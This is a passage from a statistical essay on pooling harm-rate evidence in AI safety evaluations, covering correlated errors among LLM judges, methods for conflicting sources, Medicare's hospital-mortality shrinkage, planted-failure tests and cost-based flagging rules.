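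A correlation that high is realistic. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.60 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when the models chose between answers in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 71% average for a single judge. On a general benchmark, the same three models were over 90% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

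The design-effect formula used earlier for repeated outputs also converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) make the same calculation for larger panels.

| Study | Panel | Task | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models from three providers | Safety preference pairs | 1.4 |
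| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with two prompts each | Safety preference pairs | 2.9 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | Logical relation between two sentences | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | Toxicity of online comments | 1.7 |

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. This suggests that a better pooling formula is unlikely to solve the problem.

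Choosing different kinds of grader only partly solves the problem. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier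 ones raised the equivalent number from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety pairs.

A low average correlation doesn't prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subset of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

These correlations are between errors on single items, while the several-source model assumes independent errors in a group's rate. If two graders each catch only one in eight harmful outputs in Portuguese, both graders' results will show a rate of about 0.5% for a Portuguese group whose true rate is 4%, even if the graders miss different outputs. The main risk is that graders lose sensitivity in the same groups. Item-level correlations are indirect evidence of this, since weaknesses in the same topic or language would also make errors on single items coincide.

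The effect on the example depends on how often sources are wrong. In the next table, as in the earlier invented example, 2.5% of groups are failing, with a 4% harm rate, and the rest are ordinary, with a 0.5% rate. The miss rate is the chance that a source gives about 0.5% for a failing group, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it gives about 4% for an ordinary one. We assume that misses are correlated only between the first two sources.

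| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correlation of misses | Probability that the group is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 1% | 0 | 8% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.6 | 22% |

Although the readings are the same in every row, the probability of a real failure ranges from negligible to 22% because of three quantities that are not in the readings. A faulty third source is the more likely explanation throughout, but a 22% chance of a failure at eight times the common rate is far too high to dismiss.

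### Other methods for conflicting sources

Uncertain pooling, the clustering method that Cahoy and Sedransk applied to the Florida insurance figures in 2023, shows the ambiguity by giving each possible grouping of the sources a posterior probability. For Dixie County, they found a 62% probability that the two telephone figures form a cluster apart from the Census figure, 38% that all three differ, and less than 0.1% that all three agree. (These values assume that the second telephone analysis, which had no published standard error, was twice as precise as the first.) The three sources in our example give almost the same probabilities if sources in the same cluster share one rate. The method gives only weak support to agreement, because its penalty on the number of clusters favours joining two sources over separating them by at most 1.65 to 1, however closely they match.

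The evaluator must then name one source as the best, and the method borrows only from sources that cluster with it. In Dixie County, naming the first telephone analysis gives an estimate of 36.0% and reduces its posterior standard deviation from 2.8 to 2.0 points. Naming the Census program gives 25.4%. The apparent majority consists of two analyses of the same survey, so they could share an error that clustering cannot reveal. Naming a source as the best also does little to protect its estimate if the source is imprecise. When Cahoy and Sedransk raised the standard error of the Census figure for Orange County to 17.9 points, its estimate fell from an observed 29.4% to 24.0% because the method now pooled it with lower figures. Pooling could lower a high reading in the same way in an audit with 80 outputs per group.

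A source-bias model estimates the error of each source directly. Kim, Park and Kim (2015), in *Small area estimation combining information from several sources*, developed one for Korean unemployment rates. They treat one survey as unbiased and link each other source to the true rate X by

reading = β₀ + β₁X + model error

before sampling error. The offset β₀ and slope β₁ are the same for every area, or for every area in a broad class, so the model can learn them from all areas together. With 200 groups and the standard errors in our example, the offset between two sources has a standard error of only about 0.05 points if model error is small. The slope is harder to estimate for harm rates, because most groups have nearly the same rate.

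Suppose this analysis shows that the third source reads 0.3 points too high on average. Correcting it changes the 4% to 3.7%, so a shared offset explains little of this group's result. If the other two sources have no offset and the model error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the combined rate is 1.3% with the first source as the reference and 2.4% with the third. Both are above the limit because the model doesn't allow for a source being off in one group alone. The method's weakness is that any bias the reference has in every group carries into all the corrected rates.

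Robust mixture priors come from clinical trials, where statisticians want to use earlier trials only if they agree with the new one. The prior for the new result mixes an informative part, based on the earlier data, with a vague part. Bayes' rule shifts weight to whichever part predicted the new data better. In our example, we can treat the third source as the new result and the other two as earlier data. We put 90% of the prior weight on the informative part and give the vague part a standard deviation of 3 points. The reading of 4% cuts the informative weight to about 1 in 100,000, and the estimate stays at 3.9%. If we reverse the roles, the same prior discards the third source and gives 0.6%.

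Milder conflicts are less clear-cut. If the third source's result had been 2%, the informative part would keep 75% of the weight, and the estimate would be about 1.3%. Even so, a gradual mixture appears safer than a rule that fully accepts or rejects earlier information. In Zou and Liu's tests on outside datasets, a strict rule accepted a harmful prior, while the mixture's error stayed within 7.5% of the best available choice.

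Exchangeable/non-exchangeable models, also used in clinical trials, apply this idea to every source. Each source either shares a common distribution with the others or has a separate vague prior, and the model estimates the probability of each. This is a two-part version of the source-level horseshoe. The model would assign the third source a probability close to one of being separate, so it has the same difficulty with a shared blind spot.

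A conflict test compares the group's rate implied by one source with the rate implied by the others, and measures the gap in standard errors. It does not estimate the rate itself. Leaving out each source in turn gives gaps of 2.9 for the first, 2.7 for the second and 5.6 for the third. The third source has the largest gap, but it would have the same gap if it were the only correct one. With 200 groups and three sources, a 5% test would also produce about 30 false alarms in 600 comparisons. A threshold of four standard errors nearly eliminates them when errors are normal, though rare harms need a test based on counts. The test is still useful for finding groups where the pooled estimate depends on an unverified choice between sources.

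The table collects the estimates for the example.

| Method | Reference: first source, or first two | Reference: third source |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain pooling | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Source-bias model | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Robust mixture prior | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Only the source-bias model gives the same verdict under either choice of reference, because its estimate falls between readings that cannot all be right. The other two models' verdicts depend on the reference. Their advantage over the horseshoe is that the evaluator has to state the reference explicitly. An evaluator using the horseshoe can do something similar by fixing a trusted source's local scale at 1. The model then cannot heavily discount that source for one group, and will usually resolve conflicts against the other sources.

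### Safeguards outside the pooling model

The evaluator cannot tell from the readings alone whether the source is faulty, and the easiest first check is to re-examine the flagged outputs. A reading of 4% with a standard error of 0.5 points implies about 1,500 graded outputs and about 61 flags, assuming independent outputs and no grader correction. If the true rate on the source's prompts is 0.5%, only about eight of those flags are correct. A person who checks 20 at random would confirm two or three, compared with nearly all 20 if the harm is real. People should do this check because another language model may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

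The evaluator can then test the first two sources by giving their graders ten confirmed harmful outputs. For grading alone to turn a true rate of 4% into a reading of 0.5%, a grader must miss seven of every eight harmful outputs. A grader that misses that many will catch more than half of the ten only about once in 2,000 tries, while one with 90% sensitivity will do so 99.8% of the time. If both graders catch most of the ten, the prompts probably explain the difference. The first two sources may leave out the requests that cause harm, or the third may contain too many of them, in which case its 4% needs to be reweighted to reflect ordinary use.

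Checking flags cannot find harm that every grader missed, so the evaluator needs people to label a random sample of the group's ordinary outputs, including unflagged ones. With 200 labels, a group with a true harm rate of 0.5% has about a 2% chance of showing four or more harmful outputs, and a group with a rate of 4% has about a 4% chance of showing fewer than four. The labels therefore separate the two explanations in the example without relying on any of the three sources. Labeling this many outputs would be expensive for all 200 groups but is affordable for the few with a strong conflict. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes.

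Software can suggest which apparently clean outputs to check first, but not reliably. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false statement above a true one 82% of the time on familiar data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. They also looked for contradictions, such as a model accepting both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models both accept such a pair, they have certainly shared an error, and no human label is needed to prove it. But models often accept the false statement and reject the true one, which leaves no contradiction to find. An evaluator could run a similar check by asking graders separately whether an output is harmful and whether it is harmless, but it would also miss cases where graders answer both questions wrongly.

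Bias terms shared across groups are safer in the model than a free local scale for every group and source. In the example, a shared offset moved the third reading only from 4% to 3.7%, so the warning remained. However, a single offset per source can be too general. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A single offset would mix these different errors, so an offset for each harm category fits better. An offset for each language is riskier. If a safety filter fails for all Portuguese speakers and only one source detects it, a Portuguese offset for that source would absorb the whole failure. The evaluator should add a language offset only when human labels in that language can determine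 its size.

The last safeguard keeps the model from automatically discounting a high reading. The evaluator can fit the model twice, once with free local scales for the sources and once with those scales fixed at 1, keeping the horseshoe for the groups in both. With τ₁ and τ₂ at 0.5 points, the second fit gives the example group a rate from 1.2% if the group's own scale is 1 to 1.7% if that scale is very large. The first fit can give a rate as low as 0.6%. If the two rates fall on opposite sides of the limit, the result is unresolved, and the evaluator should check the outputs before accepting the lower figure.

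Giving a high reading its full weight in the average is different from taking the highest reading as the answer. If all three sources are sound and the true rate is 0.5%, the highest of the three readings will exceed 1% about 40% of the time, but their average will do so only about 4% of the time. Across 200 such groups, the highest reading would raise about 80 false alarms and the average about eight. If the high source is faulty, giving it full weight will make the published rate too high until someone has checked the source. In the example, that check takes a review of 20 flagged outputs and perhaps 200 new labels. Automatically discounting the high reading instead could leave a group with eight times the common harm rate labelled "within the limit".

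## Testing whether pooling hides real failures

Comparing sources reveals a problem only where they disagree, but pooling can also hide harm when no single group's result looks unusual. This happened for years in the published death rates of American hospitals, and that case suggests which tests an evaluator should run before trusting pooled estimates.

### Small hospitals on Medicare's website

In 2007 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began using a new statistical model on its Hospital Compare website, which reported the share of each hospital's heart-attack patients who died within 30 days of admission. The model adjusted for patients' ages and illnesses. It also shrank each hospital's rate towards the national average, because a small hospital's raw death rate is erratic. A hospital with one patient, for example, can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. It was a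 standard hierarchical model on the log-odds scale, with one normal distribution for hospitals of every size.

Silber (2019) calculated in *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* that the shrunken estimates for the smallest fifth of hospitals gave only about 5% weight to the hospitals' own deaths, which is a κ of about 0.95. Even for very large hospitals, the weight was generally below 50%.

Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested the model on records of 208,157 heart-attack patients in 3,629 hospitals. Each small hospital had too few patients to show that its own estimate was wrong, but the small hospitals combined had enough. Their combined death rate was well above the national average, while the model estimated that their rates were close to it. Adding the number of heart-attack patients each hospital treated to the model made the estimates for small hospitals much more accurate.

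George, Ročková and colleagues (2017), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, then rebuilt the model using 377,615 patients in 4,289 hospitals. They fitted several versions to two years of records and tested them on the next six months. In the simplest revision, the average hospital effect varied linearly with the logarithm of volume. The estimated slope implies that, after adjusting for the patients' condition, the odds of death were about 60% higher at a typical hospital with 10 patients over three years than at one with 1,000.

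To check the predictions, George and colleagues matched each of the 1,302 test patients at the lowest-volume fifth of hospitals to five similar patients at the highest-volume fifth. The matching did not use any hospital's estimated effect. The table compares the deaths in this matched study with each model's predictions for the same patients.

| | Low-volume hospitals | Matched patients at high-volume hospitals | Difference (points) |
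|---|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 |
| Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Average depends on volume (straight line) | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| Average (curve) and spread depend on volume | 29.7% | 20.8% | 8.8 |
| As above, plus staffing, heart procedures and patient age | 29.6% | 21.0% | 8.6 |

At the low-volume hospitals, Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths, but 369 patients died. Chance would give a standard deviation of at most about 15 deaths, so the gap is more than four standard deviations. George and colleagues acknowledge that the matched study may have missed some differences between the patients. Such differences would affect any claim about the quality of care, but the model still predicted too few deaths with the same records available.

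### How much the ratings changed

A model can be wrong about rates without changing many decisions. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) examined this for a different treatment, heart valve replacement. The study fitted the model twice to data on 115,084 patients in 1,166 hospitals. The first version shrank every hospital's estimate towards the overall average. The second shrank each estimate towards a target that depended on the hospital's volume.

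The next table shows the deaths observed in each size band divided by the number expected for similar patients. A ratio of 1 is average. The last column shows the median hospital's ratio under the first version.

| Patients per hospital | Observed ratio, all hospitals in the band | Median ratio after shrinkage to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
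| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

With the volume-based target, the medians did not differ significantly from the observed ratios. Glance and colleagues also used Medicare's method to convert both sets of estimates to star ratings, from one to five. Of the 93 hospitals that had fewer than 25 patients and three stars under the first version, 56 dropped to one or two stars under the second. Ratings for larger hospitals changed much less often.

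Glance and colleagues conclude that Medicare's approach does not distort star ratings for hospitals above 25 cases, the minimum for publication. This is fair for the stars, which divide hospitals into five broad classes, but the rates were still wrong above that minimum. Hospitals with 25 to 49 patients had 37% more deaths than expected, yet the typical one appeared slightly better than average. An evaluator who publishes harm rates, or compares them with a fixed limit, would need accurate rates.

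### The case for shrinkage

Unpooled rates are still not a good alternative, because they produce many more false alarms. *Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) used simulated hospitals, whose true quality was known. According to the trade publication OR Manager (2016), pooled estimates missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals at low case volumes, while unpooled estimates missed 65.3%. But 38.9% of the hospitals that the unpooled method labelled low-quality were actually average, compared with 5.3% for the pooled method. For every 100 low-quality hospitals, the pooled method would therefore find about nine and raise fewer than one false alarm, while the unpooled method would find about 35 and raise 22.

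Pooled rates also tend to be better forecasts. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, cites earlier work in which shrunken rates predicted future performance better than rates from ordinary regression.

In *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a review that Medicare commissioned, Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) defend large reductions in reported variation where the true differences between hospitals are small. They recommend keeping the hierarchical model and make it a top priority to evaluate shrinkage targets that depend on hospitals' attributes. They describe using such targets as standard practice in other assessments of facilities. In 2019 Silber wrote that Medicare had not appreciably changed the model in over a decade.

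### Why the model missed the pattern

The standard model assumes that group effects average zero among groups of every size. Suppose instead that small groups have an average rate of m + d, where m is the common rate. Each estimate keeps a fraction 1 − κ of its distance from m, so the pooled estimates for small groups average

m + (1 − κ) × d

The pooled estimates are too low by κd on average, where d is a group's excess over the common rate and κ is the fraction of it that the model removes. The small groups have both the highest κ and the rates furthest above the common rate, so the model lowers their estimates the most. With Medicare's κ of about 0.95 for the smallest hospitals, nearly all of the excess disappears. Including more small hospitals would not correct this, because every estimate is off in the same direction.

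The same could happen in a safety evaluation. A language with little training data may also have few test prompts and few qualified graders, so one cause could both raise the harm rate and reduce the amount of testing. Whether it does will vary between AI systems, and the hospital studies are no evidence either way. They do show that an evaluator should not use a model that assumes in advance whether the harm rate is related to the amount of testing.

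In an invented example, an evaluator tests 100 common user groups with 400 outputs each and 100 rare ones with 40 each. The true harm rate is 0.5% in the common groups and 1.5% in the rare ones. The evaluator uses the earlier count model with a Gamma(1, 200) prior, so the pooled estimate for a group with k harmful outputs among n is (1 + k)/(200 + n).

| Groups | True rate | Average pooled estimate | Harmful outputs expected in the tests | Harmful outputs implied by the estimates |
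|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 common | 0.5% | 0.50% | 200 | 200 |
| 100 rare | 1.5% | 0.67% | 60 | 27 |

Users in the rare groups face three times the common rate, but the report would show only one and a third times. Estimating the prior from all 200 groups would shrink the rare groups' estimates even further, because the common groups supply most of the data and hardly differ from one another, which would make the fitted prior narrower.

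### Heavy tails do not solve it

A horseshoe prior shrinks a group's estimate very little if its result is far from the rest, but almost no group in this example has such a result. About 55 of the 100 rare groups will have no harmful outputs, 33 will have one, 10 will have two and two will have three or more. The true excess of one percentage point is about 0.9 standard errors for a group with 40 outputs, and when τ is small, the horseshoe shrinks a residual that size almost to zero.

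The horseshoe draws every group's local scale from the same distribution, whatever the group's size. It therefore treats the results of 100 moderately bad groups as 100 separate instances of noise. The lasso has the same problem. George and colleagues mention heavy-tailed distributions as a possible further refinement of their model, but all the improvements they report came from using attributes such as volume.

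The evaluator can fix this by changing the shrinkage target. The 4,000 outputs from the rare groups have a combined failure rate of 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.19 percentage points, so the evaluator can estimate the groups' average well even though each group has little data. In the models described earlier, changing the target means adding a term for group size to the regression that predicts m. The evaluator can still put a horseshoe prior on each group's deviation from that prediction to catch isolated failures.

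This remedy overestimates the failure rates of small groups that perform well. With a Gamma(3, 200) prior, centred on 1.5%, a rare group whose true rate is 0.5% gets an average estimate of 1.3%. Glance and colleagues report the equivalent objection from medicine, that an excellent small hospital would get a worse rating because of its size. They still favour publishing figures for very small hospitals where the risk is high, and accept that some will be misclassified. In a safety evaluation, the mistake would usually lead to more testing of a safe group, which is a smaller harm.

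Ash and colleagues warn that a hospital's volume may affect its quality of care, but may also result from it or reflect differences in patients that the risk adjustment missed. They suggest using volume from an earlier period. George and colleagues made a similar check using the number of beds each hospital had in 2008, before any of the deaths they studied, and still found a strong association with mortality. Test volume can also depend on the results, because testers often collect more outputs after they find a problem. The evaluator should therefore use the planned sample size, or the group's share of use in an earlier period, instead of the final number of outputs.

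### Comparing observed and predicted harms by group size

The first test repeats the check that revealed the flaw in Medicare's model. The evaluator sorts groups into four or five bands by size, counts the harmful outputs in each band, and compares that count with the sum of n × pooled estimate over the band's groups. If the model is correct, the two totals should differ only by chance.

In the count model, the difference between observed and predicted harms for one group has a variance of κ × n × m. For a rare group in the example, κ is 200/(200 + 40) and the variance is 0.17. Over 100 groups, the standard deviation is 4.1 harmful outputs. The expected gap is 33, or about eight standard deviations, so the test would almost certainly detect the problem. If a model has no such formula, the evaluator can simulate datasets from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and record how often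 the gap is as large as the observed gap.

The test is weaker for well-tested groups because their pooled estimates lie close to their own results, so the two totals nearly agree even if the prior is wrong. Testing predictions on new outputs avoids this problem.

A gap may reflect a different mix of requests rather than worse treatment of small groups, just as the mix of patients differed between hospitals. The death rate at low-volume hospitals was 16 points higher than at high-volume ones before matching and 8.5 points higher after. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the bands on the same types of request. Adjusting for the mix inside the model is not always enough. The 2019 simulation study *Ranking hospitals when performance and risk factors are correlated* found that rates from a random-effects model classified hospitals less accurately when patients' risk was related to the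 quality of care. Grader errors can also produce a gap, so people should check a sample of the flagged outputs from the smallest groups before anyone changes the target.

The same comparison works for any attribute the evaluator can fix in advance, such as language family, age band or grader. It cannot find an isolated failure, because a single rare group with a rate of 4% instead of 0.5% adds only 1.4 harmful outputs to its band.

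### Predicting held-out results

Next, the evaluator fits the model to part of the results and calculates how probable the fitted model makes the rest. All outputs from one prompt family should go into the same part, or the predictions will look more accurate than they are. Both parts should come from the same version of the AI system.

The evaluator compares two models by subtracting the logarithms of these probabilities. George and colleagues found that the straight-line volume model's log probability was 27.5 higher than Medicare's, so the test data were about 900 billion times as probable under the volume model. The difference was 32.1 for the curved version and 38.0 for the version with staffing and procedures.

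This is strong evidence for including volume, but a total score can hide where a model does badly. At low-volume hospitals, observed mortality was 28.3%. The version with the best score predicted 29.6%, while the simpler, straight-line version predicted 28.4%. The difference is no larger than the sampling error, so it is not a reason to prefer the straight-line version, but it shows why the evaluator should calculate the score for each size band as well as overall.

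Held-out data provide little evidence about any one small group. If a group's true failure rate is 4% and there are 40 held-out outputs, a model that predicts 4% will have a log-likelihood only about 1.0 higher, on average, than one that predicts 1%. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of less than three. The evaluator therefore has to know where the isolated failures are to test whether the model preserves them.

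### A planted-failure test

The evaluator can know this by creating the failures. The 2016 simulation by Glance and colleagues is a close precedent, since it varied the case volume and the quality of the hospitals and counted both missed failures and false alarms. A test for a safety evaluation with three sources could run as follows:

1. Start with 200 user groups and 80 graded outputs per group from each source, or 48,000 in all. Use real results if they are available, and otherwise simulate them at a harm rate of 0.5%.
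2. Pick five groups at random and raise their harm rate to 2%, 4% or 8%. To raise a rate from p to p*, change each harmless output to a harmful one with probability (p* − p)/(1 − p). For a rise from 0.5% to 4%, this is 3.5%.
3. Plant the failure in one, two or all three sources, and leave the group's results in the others unchanged.
4. Fit the model and apply the flagging rule chosen for the real evaluation.
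5. Repeat the procedure 200 times for each of the nine combinations of rate and affected sources. This gives 1,000 planted failures per combination, enough to estimate the share found with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.
6. Repeat the 4% cases with 20 and with 320 outputs per group from each source.

If the real outputs are grouped into prompt families, the planted harmful outputs should be too. The evaluator can make most of the outputs harmful for a few prompts instead of spreading the harmful outputs evenly across all prompts. If an automated grader produces the counts, planted harmful outputs should be counted as flagged only as often as the grader catches real ones.

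For each combination, the evaluator records five measures: the share of planted failures found, the number of false alarms among the other 195 groups, the average estimate for the planted groups, the share of their 95% intervals that contain the planted rate, and the weight the model leaves to the affected sources. The average error over all 200 groups should not be the main measure, because five failures barely affect it. With real background data, some false alarms may be failures nobody had noticed, so the evaluator should check them.

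The results need a baseline, and the simplest is to add the counts from all three sources and use the Gamma(1, 200) prior. If we flag every estimate above 1%, the binomial distribution gives the following results for simulated background data and independent outputs.

| Outputs per source | Planted rate | Found, 1 source affected | Found, 2 sources affected | Found, 3 sources affected | False alarms per 195 groups |
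|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 26% | 51% | 70% | 7.1 |
| 80 | 2% | 22% | 49% | 71% | 6.5 |
| 80 | 4% | 57% | 91% | 99% | 6.5 |
| 80 | 8% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 6.5 |
| 320 | 4% | 93% | over 99% | over 99% | 2.0 |

A several-source model is worth its extra complexity if it finds more of the planted failures than this baseline with no more false alarms, or the same number with fewer false alarms. It is most likely to do worse than the baseline in the column for one affected source. If the model gave that source no weight, a group with a planted rate of 4% would have only its 160 ordinary outputs left, and the rule would flag it about 5% of the time instead of 57%. At a planted rate of 8%, detection would fall from 94% to the same 5%. A detection rate near 5% would therefore mean that the local scales for sources are hiding failures.

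A fault in one source would produce the same data, so that column also gives the share of such faults that would cause an alarm. The test measures how the model treats a lone high source, and the evaluator must decide whether that treatment is acceptable.

To reproduce the hospital problem, the evaluator should also take groups with realistic, unequal sample sizes and raise the rate of harmful outputs to 1.5% in the least-tested quarter. Few of these groups will cross any threshold on their own, so the evaluator should divide the number of harmful outputs the model predicts for the whole quarter by the number observed. A ratio well below 1 means that the model predicts too few harmful outputs for these groups, which is the mistake Medicare made with hospitals.

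### Changing the prior and removing sources

The last test refits the model to the real results and a sample of the planted datasets under different assumptions. Ash and colleagues recommended that Medicare consider replacing its single normal distribution with a more flexible distribution, such as a t-distribution or a mixture. For an evaluator, the obvious comparison is among the horseshoe, lasso and normal priors. The evaluator should also halve and double the scale of the prior on τ, and fit each version with and without group size in the shrinkage target.

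Changing the tail of the prior, as in the earlier comparison of the horseshoe and the lasso, tests the estimates for single exceptional groups. An analyst can test many small groups at once by changing the shrinkage target. If their estimates move together, they depend on what the model assumes about size.

Agreement between priors can be misleading if they all shrink estimates toward the same target. In the example with 100 rare groups, the normal, lasso and horseshoe priors can all put most of the groups near 0.5%, so an evaluator who varied only the priors' tails might call the result robust. The hospital estimates changed because researchers altered the target, and Medicare's model could easily have passed a sensitivity check that didn't vary it.

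Removing each source in turn shows which findings depend on a single source. Suppose three sources each supply 80 outputs for a group, of which zero, zero and three are harmful. Under the Gamma(1, 200) prior, the estimate from all three is 0.9%, just below a limit of 1%. Without the third source it falls to 0.3%, and without either of the others it rises to 1.1%. Whether the group exceeds the limit therefore depends on which sources the evaluator includes.

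With 200 groups and three sources, this test produces 600 new estimates but needs only three extra fits. Some estimates will cross the limit because removing a source leaves fewer outputs. The planted datasets show how often this happens to ordinary groups, and so how large a change must be to justify further checks. If two sources share a grader, the evaluator should also remove them together, because removing only one leaves the shared error in place.

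## Deciding which groups to flag and what to report

Once the model has passed its tests, the evaluator has a posterior distribution for each group's harm rate and must decide which groups need action. Missing a failure is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Flagging every group whose pooled estimate exceeds the developer's limit does not account for this difference, because the pooled estimate is a posterior mean. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error, which penalises an estimate half a point too low as much as one half a point too high.

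### A flagging rule based on costs

Suppose a missed failure costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and let P be the posterior probability that a group's rate exceeds the limit. Flagging the group has an expected cost of 1 − P, because the flag is a mistake only if the rate is within the limit. Not flagging it has an expected cost of 20P. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

20P > 1 − P, or P > 1/21

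which is about 4.8%. Austin (2008), in *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, gives the general rule for hospital death rates. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(k + 1), so it is 50% when the costs are equal.

Take a limit of 1% and the earlier count model with its Gamma(1, 200) prior. A group with three harmful outputs in 80 has the posterior Gamma(4, 280). The probability that its rate exceeds 1% equals the Poisson probability of at most three events when 2.8 are expected:

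P = e^(−2.8) × (1 + 2.8 + 2.8²/2 + 2.8³/6) = 69%

For a group with no harmful outputs, the posterior is Gamma(1, 280) and only the first term remains, so P is 6.1%. P is above 4.8% for both groups, so the rule flags them, along with the rest of the 200 groups in the invented example.

A flag on a clean group means only that 80 outputs are too few to clear it. The next table shows what it would take to clear a group if every group's true rate were 0.5%.

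| Harmful outputs in 80 | Groups expected | P | Further clean outputs needed per group | Total outputs | Chance that the group stays clean and clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 6% | 25 | 3,350 | 88% |
| 1 | 54 | 23% | 201 | 10,820 | 37% |
| 2 | 11 | 47% | 357 | 3,820 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 69% | 503 | 700 | 8% |

This follow-up would take about 18,700 outputs, more than the original 16,000, and about 60 groups would still have a flag at the end.

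An evaluator can do this calculation before testing starts. With this prior, the rule clears a group after ln(k + 1)/limit − 200 clean outputs, which is 105 when k is 20. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because the users are children, the rule requires 262. For any k below about 6.4 the formula gives a negative number, so the rule would clear an untested group. A report should list untested groups separately, even if the rule clears them.

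### How the prior and the costs change the flags

The Gamma(1, 200) prior implies that 13.5% of groups, or 27 of 200, have rates above 1%. In the invented case with five failing groups, only 2.5% do. The prior's mean and variance roughly match that case, but it implies many mildly bad groups instead of a few very bad ones. The table compares P under this prior with P under the two-rate prior and under the horseshoe on the log-odds with τ at 0.1, both of which imply few exceptions.

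| Harmful outputs in 80 | Gamma(1, 200) | Two-rate prior | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 2 | 47% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 69% | 45% | 29% |

Under either of the last two priors, the evaluator flags groups with two or more harmful outputs, which comes to about 16 groups instead of 200. In the case with five failing groups, this is also the cheapest cut-off:

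| Flag groups with at least | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every group) | 0 | 195 | 195 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 64 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 28 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 39 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 60 |

About three quarters of the flags at this cut-off are false, which is acceptable only because a false alarm does much less harm than a miss. The evaluator can estimate the number of false flags by summing 1 − P over the flagged groups. In a study of lung cancer deaths in 287 Italian municipalities, *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to multiple testing in disease mapping* (Catelan, Lagazio and Biggeri, 2010) connects such posterior probabilities with the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

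A low cut-off can produce many more false alarms when there are more failures. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues (2004), in *Interpreting Posterior Relative Risk Estimates in Disease-Mapping Studies*, simulated disease counts in 532 English wards. With one model, which sorted wards into risk classes, they flagged a ward if it had more than a 5% chance of a risk over 1.5 times the expected level. This rule usually flagged 4% or fewer of the ordinary wards when there were only a few high-risk wards, but up to 52% when there were 20 high-risk clusters. Before adopting a cut-off near 5%, an evaluator should therefore count the false alarms it produces in the planted-failure test.

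The cost function is also open to question, because so far missing a rate of 1.1% has cost as much as missing one of 8%. A more realistic version keeps the cost of a false alarm fixed and makes the cost of a miss proportional to the excess over the limit. If missing a rate of 4% costs 20 false alarms, the evaluator flags a group when

20 × (expected excess)/(3 points) > 1 − P

where the expected excess counts rates below the limit as zero. Under the Gamma(1, 200) prior, a group with one harmful output has an expected excess of 0.10 points. The left side is then 0.69 and the right side 0.77, so the group needs no flag. With two harmful outputs the figures are 1.81 and 0.53. Even with the prior that flagged everyone, the evaluator would now flag only groups with two or more, or about 12 of 200 if all are ordinary.

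Austin compared three loss functions, two of which grew with the distance from the limit, using heart-attack deaths in 163 Ontario hospitals. When misses and false alarms had equal weight, all three functions flagged the same three hospitals. When a miss had twice the weight of a false alarm, they flagged eight, five and four. Austin concludes that the relative weight of the two errors matters more than the form of the function. This conclusion doesn't hold in the invented example, where two thirds of the groups have the same result and lie just above the cut-off.

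### Probabilities, lower bounds and ranks

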